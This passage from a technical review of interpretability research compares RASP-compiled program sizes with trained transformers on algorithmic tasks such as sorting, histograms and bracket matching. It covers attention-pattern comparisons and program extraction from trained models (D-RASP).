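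A head count is also hard to interpret without knowing what each head can do. When Friedman and colleagues allowed only categorical heads, their best histogram model had 24 of them and got 83.20% of tokens right. With numerical heads also available, one layer was enough for 100%. With categorical heads alone, accuracy fell to 55.89% on the double histogram but stayed above 99% on reversal, sorting and both bracket tasks.

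### Solutions that training does not find

The two-layer program for reversing a string fits within the restrictions, so a failure to learn it reflects the difficulty of the search rather than the limits of the operations. Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer models to reverse strings with up to 16 tokens and 16 symbols. Starting from random weights, three runs got about 24% of tokens right. The researchers then set the attention choices and the MLP's inputs by hand to match the program and left the rest to training. Two of three runs reached 99.9%, and the third reached 80.8%.

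The model could usually learn the subtraction in the MLP, but not which positions to attend to. If Friedman and colleagues left even one part of either attention layer random, the model failed to learn the correct solution. The ordinary two-layer transformers of 2021 had learned to reverse much longer strings, so the failure comes from the restricted form of training, not from having too few layers.

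Ordinary transformers also did better on most of the other tasks. The exceptions were the two histogram tasks, perhaps because the numerical heads in Transformer Programs have counting built in. Longer strings and larger alphabets hurt Transformer Programs more than ordinary transformers. In the hardest setting, the gap exceeded 50 points.

In their October 2026 audit, Lee and colleagues found that training can also fail when a model reaches a solution and then loses it as its choices harden. They trained five double histogram models with four layers and 16 heads per layer, using extra examples of less common cases. While the choices were still mixtures, every model at some point got more than 99.89% of whole outputs right. The final programs scored 32.0%, 77.3%, 92.1%, 96.9% and 100%.

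The early scores alone don't prove that the models had enough layers and heads, because a head that blends several variables can do things that a finished head cannot. The proof is the fifth model's success, at least for the inputs tested. The other four models had the same number of layers and heads, so they failed because of training.

### Token accuracy and whole answers

The audit covered the same seven tasks plus two versions of addition, one of which labels the digits with letters as hints. With 48 configurations and five seeds for each task, Lee and colleagues trained 2,160 models. These are the results for the best model on each task:

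| Task | Token accuracy | Sequence accuracy | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Sorting | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Reversal | 99.96% | 99.79% | 0.17 |
| Double histogram | 98.41% | 97.45% | 0.96 |
| Dyck-1 | 99.89% | 98.60% | 1.29 |
| Dyck-2 | 99.35% | 95.75% | 3.60 |
| Addition with hints | 91.52% | 39.66% | 51.86 |
| Most frequent (frequency ranking) | 82.89% | 16.45% | 66.44 |
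| Addition | 75.12% | 2.73% | 72.39 |

Token accuracy and sequence accuracy can rank tasks differently. Dyck-2 has higher token accuracy than the double histogram but lower sequence accuracy. Dyck-2's outputs are longer, with 15 labels compared with at most seven counts, and errors in the double histogram probably come in groups, since one wrong frequency can affect several positions.

For frequency ranking, the best model gets five out of six rankings wrong on inputs of at most seven values, so its token accuracy of 82.89% is weak evidence that it has nearly learned the right method. A shortage of heads probably doesn't explain the errors, because the model has 64 heads and the hand-written program has four.

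Lee and colleagues traced one of its errors. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the ranking should be 4, 3, 1, but the program returns 4, 4, 1. One head correctly counts four 4's. Before the classifier takes this count into account, the scores for the second place slightly favour the right answer:

| | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| all other contributions | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| contribution from the count of 4 | −8.584 | −1.445 |
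| total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

The counting step is correct, but the classifier uses the counts in a way that produces the wrong ranking. The hand-written program would compare the counts and sort by them.

Perfect sequence accuracy on a test sample does not guarantee a correct program. The best histogram program fails on seven copies of the symbol 4, although training used inputs of that length and alphabet. It counts the seven copies correctly but outputs 6 at every position. No training example required the answer 7, so the classifier had no label for it.

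A second histogram model of the same size failed on 42 of the 335,922 possible inputs, all of them with six or seven copies of one symbol. A random sample of 2,000 inputs would miss all 42 about 78% of the time. After Lee and colleagues added training examples with high counts, five new models of this size, with no extra layers or heads, answered every possible input correctly.

That model has four layers with two heads each, even though the task needs only one layer. The audit's search included one-layer models, but it selected for accuracy, as the earlier search did, so its best models are no better a guide to the smallest size that works.

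### Programs written by hand under the same restrictions

To find out what the restricted operations can express, Lee and colleagues wrote programs for several tasks themselves. In the table, $V$ is the number of different symbols:

| Task | Compiled size in RASP | Restricted program: layers | Heads per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Reversal | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Sorting | (2, 1) | 3 | $V$ |
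| Frequency ranking | (3, 2) | 2 | $2V$ |
| Dyck-1 | (2, 1) | 6 | 3 |
| Dyck-2 | (3, 1) with `select_best` | 6 | 5 |

The histogram and reversal programs need no extra layers or heads under the restrictions, because they only test whether two values are equal. Sorting needs "less than", so the restricted program counts each symbol separately and adds up the counts in order. This bucket sort fits into one head in RASP, where all the counts share a selector, but under the restrictions it needs a separate head for each symbol.

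Frequency ranking needs fewer layers than in RASP, but only because a lookup table computes the ranking from the count and first position of every symbol. The table's size grows roughly as $N^V$ for inputs of length $N$ with $V$ symbols, or about 262,000 entries for six symbols and a length of eight. The table also has to read far more than two variables at once, so it would not fit into the MLPs that Friedman and colleagues trained.

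The restricted program needs $n + 2$ layers to add $n$-digit numbers. When the digits in a column add up to 9, that column passes on a carry only if it receives one from the column before it, and the program resolves one such dependency per layer.

The sizes of these programs are upper bounds, like the compiled sizes, but for a different set of operations. Lee and colleagues do not claim that any of the programs is the smallest possible, and a shorter bracket program may well exist.

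Because the hand-written bracket programs use six layers, the researchers also trained six-layer models, with little gain. On Dyck-1, all five runs had lower sequence accuracy than the best four-layer model. On Dyck-2, one run reached 96.50%, compared with 95.75% for the best two-layer model, and the other four scored between 81.9% and 91.7%. None of the six-layer models learned a correct program, though the hand-written programs may also need larger lookup tables than these models had.

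On one input, the two-layer Dyck-2 model correctly outputs F when a closing bracket has the wrong type, but returns to P at the next symbol, although nothing can repair the string. The `select_best` program uses its third layer to prevent this mistake by checking whether an error has occurred at any earlier position. We would therefore expect this kind of mistake from a model without a third layer, but a single input can't show that the missing layer caused it.

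### Later versions of the method

Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025), in *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, made the heads more flexible and changed how training moves from mixtures to single choices. They searched the same range of layers and heads as Friedman and colleagues and reported accuracy and program length, but not the sizes of the models they selected. Their results are therefore evidence about how hard the programs are to find, not about how many layers or heads the programs need.

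Accuracy rose from 66.78% to 91.81% on the double histogram and from 76.44% to 80.80% on the most-frequent task. The first gain is less impressive given that the original method scored 98.40% on the double histogram in the 2023 paper. The 66.78% rerun may have been unlucky, since results on this task vary greatly between seeds. When Lee and colleagues implemented the changes themselves and tested them on frequency ranking, average token accuracy fell from 81.78% to 64.98%.

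In one comparison, Lai-Dang and colleagues replaced exact matching with attention based on numerical scores, the ability that `select_best` adds to RASP. This ability shortens a RASP program for Dyck-2 by one layer. In their trained models, the change raised Dyck-2 accuracy only from 97.98% to 98.49% and lowered accuracy on the most-frequent task.

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) restricts the model further. In its Discrete Transformer, every variable is a single number, each head copies one number from one position, and small MLPs combine two numbers at a time. The only task the paper shares with the 2021 set is a simpler form of bracket matching, in which the model decides whether the brackets balance. The best model for this task has one layer with two heads, and the program extracted from it is 98% accurate.

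The model's layer counts are not directly comparable with an encoder's because, on tasks that carry information forward, it generates its outputs one at a time and can use its previous answers as input. One layer is then enough even for running parity, since each step only has to combine the last answer with one new bit.

The searches for the best Transformer Programs were not designed to find the minimum size, but Zhang and colleagues did test models smaller than the expected minimum. One of their tasks simulates a spring with the formula $y_t = y_{t-1} - y_{t-2} + x_t$. When the model computes $y_t$, its current position already holds one of the three numbers on the right, so heads have to fetch the other two. All the one-layer models with one head failed, while all three runs with two heads and no MLP succeeded.

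The head count predicts the threshold well here because each head can copy only one number. Adding capacity made the programs longer but not more accurate. The extracted code grew from 28 lines to as many as 124 in models with up to four layers and eight heads per layer, often because several heads fetched the same number. In a model with four layers of four heads each, a penalty on the output weights cut the code from 96 lines to 34. But copying one number per head severely limits tasks that gather information from the whole input. Zhang and colleagues note that such tasks may need more layers as the input grows, whereas a single `aggregate` in RASP can average any number of positions.

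## Whether trained models carry out the program: attention patterns and extracted code

If a transformer of a program's compiled size learns the task, that size is enough, but the model may get its answers in some way other than by carrying out the program. In the 2021 experiments, transformers of the predicted sizes did well on nearly every task, but most do not seem to have followed the programs.

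### Comparing attention patterns in 2021

Weiss and colleagues compared the attention patterns of their trained models with the selectors in their programs. They found a match for the histogram with BOS, a partial match for reversal, and no match for the other six tasks. The models were trained only on inputs and outputs, so any resemblance arose without direct supervision of their attention.

In the histogram program, each position selects § and every copy of its own letter. Weiss and colleagues plotted the trained head's attention on `§aabbaabb`, where each letter occurs four times. A head that follows the program gives a fifth of its attention to § and a fifth to each of the four copies, and the trained head's pattern was close to this. The model was large enough that it could also have counted by attending evenly to all positions and collecting the share of every letter, a strategy that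 Behrens and colleagues later called inventory-based counting.

For reversal, the second layer matched the program and the first did not:

| | Program | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 reads from | all positions equally | mainly the last position |
| What this can provide | $1/n$, which gives the length $n$ | the last index, $n-1$ |
| Layer 2, at position $i$, reads from | position $n-1-i$ | position $n-1-i$ |

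The plot shows where the first head attends, not what it copies, but the second layer needs the last position's index. In RASP as defined, this method would take an extra layer, because a selector can't pick the last position until an earlier step has identified it. A transformer head can find it without that step by giving later positions higher scores. With `select_best`, the learned method has the same compiled size as the written program, (2, 1), so training models of different sizes could not have distinguished them. The learned method may also be easier to train, because every position already has its own vector, while averaging requires the model to distinguish values as close as 1/100 and 1/101.

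Weiss and colleagues judged the matches by eye and gave no numerical measure of similarity. They also didn't change the attention in a trained model to see whether its output changed.

The reversal program works at any length, so another way to check whether a model carries it out is to test the model on lengths not used in training. The small sequence-to-sequence models in *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* failed this check on strings shorter than those in training. Untrained position vectors can't explain these failures, because a shorter string uses only positions that longer strings also use. The 2021 encoders may have behaved differently.

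### Training a model to imitate the program

Weiss and colleagues also tested whether a transformer could follow their programs if trained to do so. For the double histogram, sorting and most-frequent tasks, they added a second loss, the mean squared difference between each supervised head's attention and the pattern the program prescribes.

They multiplied this loss by 100 because its raw value is small. In a string of 50 tokens, for example, a head that spreads its attention evenly when it should read from a single position has a mean squared error of only about 0.02. They trained one model per task for 250 passes through the data:

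| Task | Best accuracy without attention supervision | Accuracy with attention supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Double histogram | 99.58% | 99.9% |
| Sort | 99.96% (100 symbols) | 99.0% (52 symbols) |
| Most frequent | 95.99% | 99.9% |

All three models learned attention patterns that looked like the program's. One success per task is enough to show that a transformer of the predicted size can represent these patterns and solve the task.

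Success with the extra loss doesn't show that ordinary training would find the programs' attention patterns. The loss trains the model on how much each position should read from every other position, which can't be determined from the inputs and outputs alone. On the same three tasks, the attention of models trained without this loss did not match the programs, although two of the three models were more than 99.5% accurate. Each of those two tasks therefore has at least two good solutions at the predicted size, and ordinary training found one that the programmers had not written.

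The accuracies don't show which solution is better, because the supervised models trained for longer and the supervised sorting model had a smaller alphabet. Despite this, it was slightly less accurate than the best unsupervised sorting model, so training a model to follow a correct program does not necessarily make its answers more accurate.

A model may also reproduce the attention patterns without depending on them. The most-frequent model had two heads in each of its three layers, but the program uses only one head in the second layer and one in the third. Weiss and colleagues supervised one head in each of those two layers and left the other free. The free heads may have done part of the computation, and the feed-forward networks were also unsupervised. Disabling the free heads would have shown whether the model could do the task without them.

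### Why attention maps can mislead

Bracket matching shows that an attention map may reveal little about a model's method. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, trained two-layer decoders with one head per layer on legal bracket strings. The strings had two bracket types, fewer than 28 symbols and a maximum nesting depth of four. In the test, all the models predicted closing brackets from the preceding symbols with at least 97% accuracy.

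One obvious method is for the second layer to attend to the innermost open bracket, as in the `select_best` program. Ebrahimi and colleagues had seen this pattern in trained models, but most of Wen and colleagues' models did not show it.

To measure how much the attention patterns varied, Wen and colleagues trained models from 40 random starting points. They gave the models the same 16-symbol input and summed the squared differences between corresponding attention entries. Identical patterns would score 0, and random patterns averaged 2.85. The trained models scored 2.20 with position encodings and 2.27 without them, so even with the same architecture and training data, their attention patterns differed almost as much as random ones.

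Such different patterns can all work because a model doesn't have to look up the open bracket. Like the C-RASP program for brackets with limited nesting, its second layer can keep a separate count for each bracket type and level, adding 1 for an opening bracket and subtracting 1 for a closing one. For the prefix `([]()`, the totals are:

| | ( | [ | ] | ( | ) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
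| nesting level | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | |
| round, level 1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| square, level 2 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| round, level 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The matched pairs cancel and leave one open round bracket, so the next closing bracket must be round. A head with perfectly even attention can compute these totals as averages, and the feed-forward network only has to check which are positive.

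Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer with even attention can generate legal bracket strings of any length. When they fixed the attention to be even and trained the rest of the model, it was more than 99% accurate. An even pattern looks the same for every input, so we can't learn anything about the brackets by inspecting it.

They also proved a more general condition for two-layer models whose first layer passes on only each bracket's type and level. For such a model to be right at every length, the contributions of the two brackets in every matched pair must cancel. Otherwise, we could insert the same pair into a string until its leftover contribution outweighed the information about which bracket is still open. Cancellation restricts how a head's attention to an opening bracket compares with its attention to the matching closing bracket, but the head can still divide its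 attention among different pairs in many ways.

The program that looks up the innermost bracket and the program that counts by type and level both take two layers in this format, so a successful two-layer model is consistent with either.

Cancellation was more informative about the models' behaviour on long strings. On strings of 400 to 500 symbols, models whose matched pairs cancelled less well tended to be less accurate. Wen and colleagues then added a loss that penalised a model if its predictions changed when they put a balanced block of brackets in front of the string. Both cancellation and accuracy on long strings improved.

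An attention pattern can also look meaningful without mattering to the task. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer model to copy bracket strings, which it did with more than 96% accuracy. Copying requires no attention to other positions, because each position already holds the symbol it has to output. Yet one of the model's layers attended mainly to closing brackets, as if it were analysing the string's structure.

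Examining a single weight matrix is no more reliable. Wen and colleagues proved that removing weights from a large random transformer can make it closely approximate either of two smaller transformers. Any one matrix we choose can be identical in both pruned versions, even if the two smaller transformers compute different things.

The six mismatches in 2021 are still reasonable evidence that those models did not follow the programs step by step, because their heads read from different positions than the programs specify. The histogram match is weaker evidence that the model followed its program, since nobody tested whether the model's output depended on the matching attention pattern. Gatmiry and colleagues ran this kind of test in their sorting experiment, where switching off the second layer's attention showed which models needed both layers.

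### Turning a trained model into a program

Huang and colleagues apply this kind of intervention to the whole model. They first rewrite a trained decoder as a program in a RASP variant called D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), then remove every part that does not affect the model's answers.

D-RASP selectors contain numerical scores instead of true and false, and `aggregate` turns the scores into weights with softmax, as a real head does. This makes an exact translation possible if the model's normalisation steps are linear. Huang and colleagues prove that D-RASP and C-RASP define the same functions if programs round their results, use only weights based on fractions and cannot use positions.

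The translation creates a separate variable for each route information can take through the model. In a model with one layer and one head, the program starts with two variables, the tokens and the positions. The head can compare tokens with tokens, positions with positions, or one with the other in either direction, which takes four selectors. It can then collect tokens or positions, which takes two `aggregate` steps. Including the lines for the feed-forward network and the output, the program has 13 lines.

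The number of variables grows quickly with depth. In a model with four heads per layer, each head makes a new version of every existing variable, so there are five times as many after the heads. Giving each variable its own feed-forward step doubles the number again. Each layer therefore multiplies the number of variables by ten:

| Layers, with four heads each | Variables | Lines before pruning |
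|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 56 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 16,201,616 |

The number of lines grows even faster because selectors compare pairs of variables.

To shorten the program, Huang and colleagues give each connection in the model a gate that training can close. Closing a gate replaces the information on that connection with a constant, so later steps can't use it. The training loss penalises open gates and any difference between the pruned model's outputs and the original's. The remaining connections reproduce most of the original's behaviour. The method prunes large groups of connections first, which avoids writing out all 16 million lines.

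The next step is to replace the remaining matrices and feed-forward networks with simple operations from a library, such as "key equals query". About a third of the selectors in the final programs come from this library, but only 19% of the feed-forward operations do. A person has to interpret the rest by looking at which inputs produce which outputs.

An extraction counts as successful if a pruned program agrees with the original model on at least 90% of inputs. The two disagree on an input if their predictions differ at any position that counted in training. The inputs have up to 150 tokens, three times the training length. The method selects the shortest program that passes.

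A model trained to copy strings without repeated tokens provides a clear example. Its program has two attention steps:

1. Each position copies the token just before it.
2. The current position finds the place where that stored token equals its own token, and copies the token there.

Suppose the string is `cab` and the model has just output `c`. The `a` in the input has `c` stored as its previous token, so the model outputs `a` next. Here the trained model carries out a RASP program that researchers had already proposed for the task. The extracted sorting program, however, differs from the two-layer program of 2021 because it repeatedly picks the next larger number.

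### Which models yield a program

Huang and colleagues tried the method on 28 tasks. The formal languages are sets of strings for which the model predicts the possible next symbols:

| | Tasks | Length generalization | Successful extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Formal languages | 17 | 14 | 9 |

All the successes were on tasks where the models generalized to longer inputs than they were trained on. The algorithmic tasks where they failed to do so were parity, binary addition, and copying strings with repeated symbols from a two-symbol alphabet.

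The 90% requirement applies to the pruned programs before the final simplification, which lowered agreement in a few cases. Agreement fell from 92% to 80% for one model on a task that combines three majority votes, and from 94% to 86% for one counting model. Some of the easiest programs to read are therefore less faithful than the threshold suggests, although agreement averaged 95% across all the successful extractions.

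To check whether the result depends on the random seed, Huang and colleagues trained ten models for each of the eight algorithmic tasks:

| Task | Models with length generalization | Successful extractions | Different sets of connections | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent symbol | 10 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Majority of two symbols | 10 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Three interleaved majorities | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
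| Counting between two numbers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Copying, no repeated tokens | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Copying backwards, no repeated tokens | 8 | 9 | 5 | 4 |

For the most frequent symbol, all ten models produced the same program, even though pruning left seven different sets of connections. The models placed the same computation in different parts of the network, so comparing individual heads would have overstated their differences.

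Two models for copying strings without repeated pairs had the same size, two layers with four heads each, but used different methods. One used a feed-forward network to combine each token with the two before it into a single code, and then matched these codes. The other used only attention steps. A correct prediction of size can therefore leave several algorithms possible.

The table also shows that length generalization and successful extraction do not always occur together. The two models that yielded a program for interleaved majorities did not generalize to longer inputs, and three models that copied strings without repeated pairs generalized but yielded no program. Most of the 80 models have both or neither, but at least six have only one.

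The extracted program can also vary with the strength of the penalty on open gates, but usually not by much. For 17 of 21 models, every acceptable pruning run kept either a subset or a superset of the connections in the published program. For 10 of them, every acceptable run gave the same program.

### How many layers a model uses

A model may have many more layers than its program needs. Huang and colleagues trained two models to name the most frequent symbol in a string, a simpler task than the 2021 frequency ranking. One had a single layer and the other had four, with four heads in each layer. Pruning reduced the smaller model's 56-line program and the larger model's 16,201,616-line program to the same three lines. A single `aggregate` finds each symbol's share of the input, an output step gives the largest share the highest score, and the last line makes the prediction. One of the larger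 model's 16 heads is enough to reproduce its answers.

Some models need no attention. One formal language consists of a block of a's followed by blocks of b's, c's, d's and e's. Each symbol determines which symbols may follow it, so the program extracted from a one-layer model has no `aggregate`. The four-layer model for brackets nested up to twelve deep needed attention heads only in its first layer.

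The number of layers in a successful model is a poor estimate of the number its task requires. If a program predicts that a task needs one layer, a four-layer model that succeeds at it doesn't contradict the prediction, because three of its layers may be unnecessary.

Pruning shows which parts are enough, but not necessarily which parts the original model uses. Several heads could compute the same shares, and the penalty on open gates would favour keeping only one of them. The three-line program is good evidence that one layer can do what the four-layer model does, but weaker evidence that the original model didn't use the other heads.

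### Where extraction fails

Normalisation caused all five failures among the formal languages with length generalization. This step divides each vector by a number that depends on the vector, which D-RASP cannot express. Huang and colleagues replace that number with a constant trained to preserve the model's behaviour. For these five models, no replacement kept agreement with the original model at 90%.

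In one of the five cases, the failure fits the theory because C-RASP cannot express the language, which consists of the strings of 0's, 1's and 2's that have at least one 0 and no 1 after the last 0. The model was still 100% accurate on strings of up to 150 symbols, but the random test strings may have missed the hard cases. A short program does exist for brackets with a maximum depth of three, so the failure in that case shows that the method can miss models that might have a simple explanation.

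Extraction usually failed for models that did not generalize to longer inputs, possibly because the program had to reproduce their erratic answers on those inputs. Huang and colleagues tested this explanation on six models that were at least 99.4% accurate at the training lengths but did badly on the longest inputs. When they required the program to match the model only at the training lengths, extraction succeeded for three models and still failed for the other three. Near-perfect accuracy at the training lengths, which is all that the 2021 experiments measured, therefore does not guarantee that a model contains a short program.

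The same was true during training. After 1,400 steps, a model trained to copy strings without repeated tokens was 99.9% accurate at the training lengths and 81.0% accurate on the longest inputs. Code extraction failed at that point but succeeded at the end of training, when the model was 99.1% accurate on the longest inputs.

An extracted program is also hard to verify because nobody knows in advance which algorithm a trained model uses. Compiled models avoid this problem because their programs are known. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* describes them as an effective benchmark for interpretability methods and lists collections of 121 and 86 RASP programs. But these models have all-or-nothing attention, so a method that works on them may fail on models with ordinary trained weights. For trained models, Huang and colleagues have to rely on agreement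 with the original model and on the effects of cutting connections.

All their models were small decoders, with at most four layers and a width of 256, and each learned a single task. The 2021 models were encoders, so the results do not show which algorithms those models used. Huang and colleagues think a short program is unlikely to describe a whole language model, because language models are trained on such varied data. A short program might still describe parts of one. Other researchers have found heads in real language models that perform the same two steps as the copying program.
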